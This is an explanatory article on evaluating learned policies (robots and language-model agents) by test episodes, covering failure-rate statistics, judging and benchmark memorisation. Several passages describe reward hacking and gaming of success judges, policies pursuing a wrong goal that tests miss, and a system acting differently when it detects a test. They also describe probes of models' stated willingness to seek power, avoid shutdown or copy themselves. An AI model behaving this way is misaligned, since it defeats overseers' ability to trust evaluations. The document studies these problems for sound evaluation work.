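# Are random or fixed test episodes enough to check that a learned behaviour matches human intent?

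## What does it mean to check a learned behaviour by watching test episodes?

A learned system gets its behaviour from training, not from step-by-step instructions written by a person. Common examples are robot arms, driving systems and language models that carry out tasks on computers. Training produces a *policy*, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation. The network consists of a very large number of learned weights, and a person cannot simply read them to find out what the system will do. So developers mostly run the system in a set of test situations, watch or score what happens, and decide from that whether it behaves as they intended. Whether this is enough depends partly on how they choose the situations and judge the runs, and partly on what they want to conclude.

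### The check, step by step

Suppose engineers are building a robot to carry dirty cups to the kitchen sink. They first train a policy, perhaps by having it copy human demonstrations, or perhaps by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions and training makes those that get a higher numerical reward more likely. They then pick starting situations, each with a particular kitchen and particular positions for the cup and the robot. From each situation they run an *episode* (also called a rollout), which is a single run that ends when the cup is in the sink, something breaks, or time runs out. A *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each episode was acceptable, and the engineers report the average.

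If $y_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the success rate over $n$ episodes is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of ways to encode robot actions for neural networks, reports the percentage of good episodes for its policies. Forty-seven good episodes out of fifty give 94%.

Testers have the most freedom in choosing the starting situations. A *fixed test set* is a list that they choose once and reuse for every system. RoboDojo, a benchmark (a shared set of test tasks) for two-armed robots, works this way. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which uses RoboDojo, describes three public seeds that each specify 50 predetermined layouts per task. With *random test episodes*, testers draw new starting situations by chance from a stated distribution. For the simulated half of *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models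 for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute sampled starting conditions from the distribution that had produced the training data, but never reused an exact condition from training. Every policy in a comparison got the same draws, so none had an easier set.

A benchmark can describe its test episodes as "random" even when they are a fixed set. For 12 of its 42 simulated tasks, RoboDojo has 25 "standard" episodes and 25 "random" ones, which vary the background, clutter, objects and lighting. But the public layouts come from a fixed list, so the next system is tested on the same ones.

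Either method has a *test distribution*, which is how likely each situation is to appear in the test. The *operating distribution* is how likely each situation is to appear in real use. The two can differ, and the success rate depends heavily on the test distribution. The Toyota team acknowledge that they could raise or lower absolute success rates by narrowing or broadening the starting conditions. They aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. A 50% success rate from such a test is useful for comparing two policies, but it is a very poor estimate of how often a robot will fail in somebody's house.

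*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines the problem formally. Real environments are drawn from a distribution, each run gets a score between 0 and 1, and the true mean is the average score over the whole distribution. The tester never sees the true mean and has to estimate it from a limited number of trials.

### Judge, reward and intent

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and sort them by where the verdict comes from: a person, a written rule, a learned model, or signals inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. People give the verdicts closest to the intended task, but their time is expensive and they can be inconsistent. A written rule costs almost nothing to apply once it exists, but it is reliable only as far as it represents the task.

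The Toyota team used both. In simulation, a rule marks success when, for instance, the centre of an apple is within a small distance of the centre of a bin. With real robots, people answered yes-or-no questions about each episode. A separate group rechecked about a quarter of the episodes and disagreed with the recorded success in 2.31% of cases. Small choices about how to judge episodes can affect the results more than these disagreements. On one task, turning a mug the right way up, the policies did better on real robots than in simulation. The team suspected this was because the simulator stopped every episode at a time limit, while a human operator let the real robot continue. When the team cut the real episodes off at the simulator's limit, the real success rate dropped to a similarly low level.

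Testers also define success differently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. One paper in the survey counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to situations or actions. Engineers use one to train a system, and theorists also use one to describe what a system seems to aim at. Reward can arrive late, so it is often more useful to ask what an action leads to. The *action value*, written $Q$, is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, write it as

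$$Q_R^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy the system follows afterwards. The factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Intent* is what the people responsible want the system to do, including what they never wrote down. The cup robot's engineers might write a reward function that gives 1 when a cup ends up in the sink. They also want the robot to avoid breaking the cup or stepping on the cat, but the reward function has no term for either. A robot that threw cups into the sink from across the room would earn full reward, and it would also get a perfect test score if the judge applies the same rule.

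This worry is realistic. Abuelsamen describes PhysHOI, a 2023 system that learns to imitate recordings of people handling objects. Its imitation reward is highest when the hand never touches the object, because contact disturbs the motion that the system is supposed to copy. Judges can go wrong in a similar way. D-Grasp, a 2022 paper on a grasping system, notes that a simulated hand that sinks deep into an object can raise the success rate, since the object gets caught inside the hand and cannot fall. Abuelsamen's remedy is to use a measure that the policy never optimised, but this helps only with faults that somebody thought to measure.

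For language-model agents, the gap between the written criterion and the intent is, if anything, wider. In an episode, the model plans, calls software tools and reads the results, and the order of these steps can matter as much as the final output. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating such agents. It points out that classical software testing assumes requirements that a tester can state explicitly. Goals like "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately" depend on context and on what happened earlier in the episode. The same starting situation can also lead to different episodes on different runs, so a tester has to decide how much variation is acceptable.

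### How many episodes people run

Published robot evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly use between 10 and 200 episodes per task. The Toyota team are among the more careful, running 50 real and 200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, policy and test condition. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prescribes 50 simulated episodes for each of 42 tasks, 2,100 in total, and 10 real-robot trials for each of 18 tasks. Operators restore a recorded layout before each real trial, and three people then score the recording double-blind. The organisers also run submitted systems on hidden layouts to discourage developers from tuning policies to the public ones, but they use these runs only as a consistency check, not as the main score.

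Many evaluations use fewer episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, uses 10 per task and reports that the success rate on a single task is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 episodes to draw conclusions about one task. Few evaluations on real hardware come near that. Only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey state how many trials a reported rate is based on. Among the 39 that give a number of real trials for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15.

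Cost explains much of this, and even simulated episodes can be expensive. In *JustRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, the model reads several million tokens (word fragments) in one simulated episode. Running the full 2,100 episodes for every design was too expensive, so the study uses a reduced set of 111. In that set, 19 of the 42 tasks get a single layout each, and only the tasks whose scores had varied most get repeated episodes. The study presents the reduced set as a way to compare designs, not as a replacement for the full evaluation.

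An evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large language model, is a good example of the results readers get from test episodes. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the model control RoboDojo's simulated robot directly, without training it for the job. It succeeded in 472 of 2,100 episodes (22.48%), a higher rate than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which had 19.34%. They also report a score of 28.97 out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress, because a success rate counts a robot that nearly finishes the task as a failure, the same as one that never moves.

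Astra's performance varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. It succeeded in 60% of episodes on a task that involves arranging the largest number, where no public policy exceeded 5%. It never succeeded on a task that requires picking out a matching game tile, although one public policy reached 90%. Success rates for single tasks also don't show how an episode went wrong. Astra scored 2% on building a tower, and in one recorded episode the robot knocked over the tower it was adding to while reaching for the next block. Somebody had to watch the episode to learn that, and nobody is likely to watch all 2,100 episodes closely.

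### Three claims that a good score might support

Now suppose the cup robot is faulty because it has learned to carry the cup to the window and let go. The training and test kitchens come from the same 1,000 equally likely layouts, and the sink is under the window in 998 of them. The cup lands in the sink in those 998 kitchens and on the floor in the other two.

We can treat the choice of destination as a single action, with a reward of 1 for a cup in the sink, ignoring the discount factor. In the 998 ordinary kitchens, "go to the window" and "go to the sink" both have an action value of 1 and look the same on video. In the two odd kitchens, "go to the window" has a value of 0 and "go to the sink" has a value of 1, so only those two layouts can provide evidence that distinguishes the faulty robot from a sound one.

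The engineers run 50 random episodes and all of them succeed, as will usually happen. They could take this result to support any of three claims.

The weakest claim, the *score claim*, is that the robot did well on these 50 episodes. It is only about the past, so it is true as long as the judge made no mistakes, and it is enough for a leaderboard.

The *rate claim* is that the robot's failure rate in real use is below some figure, say one in a hundred. To support it, engineers must infer from the episodes they saw to episodes nobody has run yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the conditions for this inference for prediction models, and these carry over well enough to policies. The test cases must be independent of the system, which means, for example, that it hasn't trained on them. They must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there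 must be enough of them for the purpose. If these conditions hold, the average on the test is a fair estimate of the average on new cases *from that distribution*.

If real kitchens come in the same proportions as the test kitchens, the window robot fails in 0.2% of them and the rate claim is true. If the manufacturer sells it in apartment blocks where three kitchens in ten have the sink on an inside wall, it fails in 30% of them, even though its policy and perfect test record are the same. A larger sample does not solve this problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that statistical bounds computed from test trials do not establish robustness to a change of distribution. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the related point that, for AI benchmarks in general, even good evidence of a capability does not by itself show that the test result will hold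 in practice.

The *goal claim* is that the robot pursues the intended goal in every situation. "Pursues" need not imply that the robot has desires. It can just mean that, across situations, the robot takes actions that tend to get cups into sinks. This claim is false for the window robot, and it was already false during the 50 clean episodes.

Brown and colleagues give a precise condition of this kind. Write $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ for the total reward, by the human's own reward function $R$, that policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $s$, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ for the most that any policy could expect. The policy is $\epsilon$-value aligned if

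$$V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every situation } s$$

The words "for every" are important. Averaged over the 1,000 kitchens, the window robot falls short of the best possible policy by only 0.002, so it would pass a test on the average with $\epsilon$ set at 0.01. But in each of the two odd kitchens it falls short by 1, the entire reward available, so it fails Brown and colleagues' condition for any $\epsilon$ below 1. They therefore treat verifying alignment as a different problem from policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward a policy would collect overall.

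Their condition is stricter than the goal claim in that it also requires competence. A second robot might always head for the sink but drop one cup in twenty on the way. It would have the goal its engineers intended, but its 5% failure rate would be twenty-five times that of the window robot in the test kitchens. An engineer who chose between the two by success rate would pick the window robot.

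## How much does a run of clean random episodes prove?

Random episodes are best suited to supporting the rate claim, which is that a system's failure rate in real use is below some figure. Software engineers had to support such claims long before robots learned from data, and most of their reasoning also applies to learned behaviour.

### The case for drawing episodes at random

John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, built his method around the *operational profile*. Musa (1999) defines it as the complete set of functions a system performs, with the probability of each. In his example, a telephone service called Fone Follower, answered voice calls for subscribers without pagers make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. A tester who draws cases in these proportions tests the service as its customers will use it.

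For a learned policy, the operational profile is the operating distribution. Write $D(s)$ for the probability that situation $s$ comes up in real use, and $f(s)$ for the probability that the policy fails there. The failure rate in use is then

$$p = \sum_s D(s)\, f(s)$$

If engineers draw their test situations from $D$, each episode fails with probability exactly $p$. The share of failures in the test is therefore an unbiased estimate of $p$, whatever $f$ looks like, and the engineers need no theory about where the faults are. If they chose kitchens that looked difficult instead, they might find more failures, but the share of failures would no longer estimate $p$. (They can correct for this if they know how much they over-represented each kind of kitchen, a technique called importance sampling.)

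The number of possible situations doesn't affect how good the estimate is, so three thousand random draws work as well for a billion kitchens as for a thousand. Random draws also weight each fault by how often customers will run into it, which is usually what a manufacturer needs to know.

### The bound after a clean run

Suppose that $n$ independent episodes all succeed. With a true failure rate of $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

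$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives exact limits and the chance that a test of the same length misses the window robot's fault. The robot drops the cup on the floor in 2 of its 1,000 equally likely kitchens.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing the window fault |
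|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 98% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The 95% means that engineers who always compute the limit this way will set it below the true failure rate in at most one test in twenty. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the limit. To say that, they would have to state what they believed about the robot's failure rate before the test.

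*Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot policies with memory, does this by treating every success rate as equally likely at the start. After 50 clean episodes, that assumption gives a 95% limit of 5.7%, almost the same as before. It also implies that after $n$ successes in a row, the probability that the next $m$ episodes all succeed is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. With 50 of each, that is 51/101, so 50 clean episodes justify only about even odds that the next 50 will be clean too. Engineers may have good reasons to start out more optimistic, but then part of their confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

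For the window robot, 100 random layouts miss the fault with probability $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the engineers need 1,497 episodes. That is more than the number of layouts, because random draws repeat some kitchens and skip others. Running each of the 1,000 layouts once would be better here, but the engineers can't do this with real kitchens, since nobody has a complete list.

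The limit shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. A clean run can therefore support the rate claim at some level, but no number of random draws from an open-ended set of situations can establish the goal claim, which covers every situation.

### When a few episodes fail

A more typical robot result is 48 successes in 50 episodes. The standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, finds the range of failure rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With $k$ failures, the upper end of a 95% interval is the $p$ that solves

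$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

and the lower end comes from the same calculation on the other tail. For two failures in 50, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 13.7%, which means a success rate between 86.3% and 99.5%.

The textbook normal approximation gives 96% plus or minus 5.4 points, a range that extends above 100%. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, reject this approximation for safety work because its intervals miss the true value too often when the rate is near 0 or 1, and a good system's failure rate will be near 0. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a better approximation, for results based on ten trials. Nine successes out of ten give a range of 60% to 98%. Ten out of ten give 72% to 100%, so a system with a perfect score on ten trials could still fail more than a quarter of the time.

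GS and colleagues turn the exact limit into an acceptance test for customers who buy a policy they can't inspect, such as a telecoms operator buying a controller for its radio network. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses the goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't look safe by ending its episodes early. The customer accepts the policy only if the upper limit on its failure rate is below a threshold chosen in advance. At 90% confidence, 45 clean episodes are enough for a threshold of 5%.

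*READY or Not* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that businesses use, and notes that an observed success rate above the target is not enough. By this rule, 48 successes in 50 (96%) would not qualify a system for a 90% target, because the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate is 87.9%.

Comparing two policies takes even more episodes because both results are uncertain. *Physical AI* gives about 356 independent trials per policy as the number needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

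### Very rare failures

A 1% failure rate may be fine for a robot that carries cups, but safety engineers often need a far lower rate. Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table in which Musa bases the acceptable failure rate on the damage a failure causes. For a failure that costs $1,000, the target is one per 1,000 hours, or about one every six weeks. For a failure that kills hundreds of people, it is one per billion hours, or one in 114,000 years.

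The rule of three also works for hours of continuous running. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because doing so would take an impractical amount of testing. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become less frequent as engineers fix faults, do not remove the need for this much testing. The same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software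 were often near or beyond the limit of what engineers could demonstrate. They recalled in 2011 that the paper was prompted by a requirement of less than one failure per billion hours for some safety-critical systems.

The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. *Logic of self-driving car policy escapes RAND corporation* (Blum, 2016) gives this figure as the starting point of a RAND Corporation study. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take close to 10 billion miles, because the estimate would require data on nearly a hundred deaths.

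In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what the developer wants to show about deaths and injuries. The fleets of 2016 would have taken tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so they concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same number of miles. Blum complained that the study reached a mathematically obvious conclusion and missed the policy question. The calculation is short, but it still rules out one common way of arguing that a new system is safe.

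These results are about extreme targets, and testing can do much better with moderate ones. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

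### Learning more from the same episodes

The rule of three reduces each episode to a pass or a fail. Testers can often record more than this and use the extra detail to draw inferences about behaviour they haven't seen yet.

One method comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose the engineers watch 200 random episodes and sort them by *how* the robot carried the cup. Most episodes fall into a few common kinds, but six kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode shows a kind of behaviour not yet seen is

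$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, let kind $k$ occur with probability $p_k$. It appears exactly once in $n$ episodes with probability $np_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is also the chance that an episode shows a kind of behaviour that was absent from the previous $n-1$ episodes. Many behaviours seen only once therefore suggest that more new ones will appear. If all 200 episodes succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.5%, but the engineers should still expect a new behaviour in about one episode in 33, and it may or may not be acceptable.

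The estimate depends on how people sort the episodes. Finer sorting gives more one-off kinds and a higher estimate. A judge who cannot tell two behaviours apart will group them together, as happens with the window robot. In 100 clean episodes the robot always appears to carry the cup to the sink, so $N_1$ is 0 and the estimate is 0%, although the true chance of something new is 0.2%. An estimate of zero is not an upper limit on that chance, so engineers still need the rule of three.

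Rare behaviour is a more pressing problem for language models because people use these models so much. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1%, the limit after 3,000 clean episodes, would mean 1,000 failures a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at this scale from a much smaller test.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, a single run will probably look clean, but the elicitation probability is 1%. Jones and colleagues measure this probability by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.

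Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries with a score above $\psi$. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

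$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries in deployment, they extend the line to $S = 1/n$ and convert the score there back into a probability. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore give a forecast for 100,000.

A small chance of harm on each query can become a large chance over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

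To check the method, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Claude models from 2024, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

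In a second experiment, closer to the question of what a system will choose to do, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no instructions in the test had led the model to choose the bad answer, the forecasts of its highest probability of choosing it were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The improvement is modest, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

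The method works only if the risk is spread across queries, so that mild cases in a small test can be used to predict worse ones elsewhere. The window robot has no mild cases, because in any given kitchen it either always fails or never does. After a clean test, the ten highest values are all zero and there is no line to fit. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

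Robot researchers have looked for savings as well, because each real episode takes up a person's time. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Let $Y_i$ be the score in real environment $i$ and $f_i$ the score in its simulated copy. In the simplest version, the estimate of real performance is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

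The first term is the average over $N$ extra simulations. The second is the simulator's average error in the $n$ environments that the researchers tested both in simulation and in reality, so a simulator that overstates performance does not bias the estimate.

The number of real trials that simulation saves depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports a saving of over 25% for a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested on about 120 other objects, where the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. With that policy's hardest starting position excluded, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation no longer helped.

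Testers can also save trials by stopping early, but they need a statistical test designed for it. An ordinary test's stated error rate holds only if they fix the number of trials in advance. If they see an inconclusive result, add ten more trials and test again, they are more likely to find a "significant" difference by chance. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a test that compares two policies and allows a decision after every pair of trials, up to a maximum set beforehand. It spreads the permitted risk of a false conclusion over all these decisions. In their experiments, it needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods of this kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to scores finer than pass or fail, so each trial provides more information.

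These savings are useful for a laboratory that compares policies all year, but they make much less difference to the search for rare faults. If a 25% saving carried over to the window robot, the engineers would still need more than 1,100 episodes.

### When the assumptions fail

All these figures assume independent episodes, a system that stays the same, a reliable judge and a test distribution that matches real use. Testers can break any of these assumptions without noticing, and the true limit is then usually worse than the one they calculate.

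*Independence* is easy to lose with real robots. *Physical AI* notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. If engineers run five episodes in each of ten kitchens, and success depends only on the kitchen, they have ten independent results, not 50. A clean run then gives an upper limit of 25.9% on the failure rate, instead of 5.8%. The tomato-robot researchers avoided this mistake by averaging each object's scores from five starting positions and counting the object once. GS and colleagues, who work in simulation, reset everything and draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode.

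A similar problem arises when researchers pool tasks. Ten clean episodes on each of 42 tasks, 420 in all, give a limit of 0.7% on the average failure rate across those tasks, but the limit for any single task is still 25.9%.

*The system has to stay the same* because the clean episodes are evidence about the version that produced them. If a car maker changes its driving software after 200 million miles, it can add the next 100 million to the total only if it can argue that the change introduced no new faults. Choosing a version by its test results also weakens the evidence, though less obviously. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate policies on 50 random episodes each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 5.8%. The chance that at least one has a clean run is 64%, and the team will naturally pick that one. *READY or Not* deals with this by making all design choices on one set of cases,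 freezing the result, and testing it on another. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test also breaks the assumption, even if nobody has changed the system.

*A judge who misses failures* makes the limit too low. If the judge overlooks a fraction $m$ of them at random, the rule of three becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

A judge who overlooks half of the failures doubles the limit, to nearly 12% after 50 clean episodes. For a kind of failure that the judge never recognises, $m$ is 1 and there is no limit. Even small rates of judging error matter when failures are rare. When the Toyota team rechecked its human judgements, the second group disagreed with about 2.3% of them. At that rate, 3,000 episodes would produce around 70 disputed judgements, far too many to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

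*A mismatch between the test and real use* can weaken the evidence from clean episodes the most. If no situation is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $w$ times the rate under test conditions. In the apartment blocks, 30% of kitchens have the sink on an inside wall, compared with 0.2% in the test distribution, so $w$ is 150. The 3,000 clean episodes needed to limit the failure rate to 0.1% under test conditions therefore limit it only to 15% in those blocks. If the test distribution leaves out a kind of kitchen, even a million clean episodes put no limit on how often the robot fails there.

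## What can a fixed or familiar set of test environments hide?

A robot can pass a test by repeating movements it memorised in training if the test scenes look enough like the training scenes. It can also pass while pursuing the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one require the same actions in every test scene. Running more episodes of the same test won't reveal either fault, because the robot will pass those too. The most detailed evidence on memorised movements comes from LIBERO, a robot benchmark, and the best-known example of a wrong goal comes from a video game.

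### Passing LIBERO from memory

LIBERO is a 2023 set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers use it to test *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each of the 40 tasks has 50 fixed starting layouts, so a full test takes 2,000 episodes. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of them.

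In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) measured a success rate of 97.6% for a model called VLA-JEPA, using a sample that is very large for robotics. If the episodes are independent, the sampling error is only about ±0.7 percentage points. But the test scenes have the same tasks, instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training scenes, and only the objects' positions change slightly. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, note that LIBERO places each object within a region 2 to 5 cm wide. An arm that always reached for the middle of that region would never miss the object's position by more than a few centimetres.

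*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the scenes change more. It altered the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background, and ran 50 episodes per task. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the carmaker Leapmotor about its own robot policy, gives average success rates for each kind of change. The standard scores come from separate evaluations, so small differences between policies in that column mean little.

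| Policy | Standard LIBERO (%) | New object look | Moved objects | Reworded instruction | New task | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 95.8 | 0.8 | 52.8 |
| OpenVLA | above 90 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| π0 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| Leap-VLA | 96.3 | 90.0 | 9.5 | 85.7 | 20.4 | 45.1 |

The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the objects moved or the task changed, even though the new tasks were close to those in training. Small shifts in position were enough to cause this. Both models failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

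When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. A robot like this can carry on with the old task after receiving a new instruction, and a judge who checks only whether the new task is complete will record an ordinary failure.

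Zhou and colleagues conclude that results above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorisation. They also regard the high scores for reworded instructions as illusory, because new wording won't affect a policy that ignores its instruction. (In their introduction, they mention severe sensitivity to small wording changes, but the averages in the table don't show it.) The standard test requires little language. Sawada and Kasahara measured a 93.9% success rate on it for MINERVA, a tiny model that cannot read free-form instructions and only looks up which of the known tasks to perform.

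The evidence does not fully support the claim of memorisation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same research group, describes the same odd episodes but says that they do not by themselves establish memorisation as the cause. At least some of them may have another explanation. Yang and colleagues point out that these models train only on successful demonstrations, so they never see a case where the right response is to stop. Their own policy also kept handling objects when the one named in the instruction was missing. A robot that grabs the soup may have failed to detect the difference, or it may never have learned to decline a task.

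Some results are also hard to reconcile with pure replay. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 61.9% of episodes in which the object started in a new place or moved during the task. A robot that replayed one fixed movement could not do this. Most of the other policies in that comparison succeeded in between 21% and 43% of episodes, so models seem to vary a lot in how much they depend on familiar positions.

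### Harder tests built on LIBERO

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how far performance falls under a wider range of changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 22 kinds of change that are in place before the episode starts and 20 that happen while the robot is working. On the eight tasks set aside for testing, 17 policies had success rates between 63.8% and 98.5% without any change. Their average success rates fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% with changes made beforehand, and to between 35.3% and 81.8% with changes during the episode.

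The standard scores also did not predict how the policies would rank when changes happened mid-task. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% vs. 93.3%) but less often with mid-task changes (70.1% vs. 73.8%). LingBot-VA, the best policy under those changes, still succeeded in 81.8% of episodes. Most policies also performed well with reworded instructions.

Real kitchens rarely change in only one way. For their benchmark LIBERO-CTRL, Sawada and Kasahara tested every policy on the same 400 configurations, each with a task, a starting layout and a particular setting for each of six kinds of change. These affect the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, image quality, how accurately the arm follows commands, and the wording of the instruction. They ran every configuration at three severities, with each change alone and then with all six together.

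VLA-JEPA succeeded in 87% of configurations with all six mild changes at once. This is good evidence that it can tolerate some disturbance, but LIBERO-CTRL keeps objects within LIBERO's usual small regions, so a policy could still steer towards a memorised place on the table. PredVLA, a much smaller model, fell from 79.3% on standard LIBERO to 1.2%, mainly because it could not handle reworded instructions.

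Three-quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures under the six mild changes came in configurations where it had succeeded with each change separately. Chance may account for part of this, since its actions are partly random. But OpenVLA-OFT's actions are not random, and at moderate severity it failed 13.5% of configurations with the changes combined, despite passing with each change alone. It passed another 13.75% with the changes combined, despite failing with at least one of them alone. These effects nearly cancelled out, so a tester who compared only the success rates would have seen almost no difference, even though more than a quarter of the outcomes had switched.

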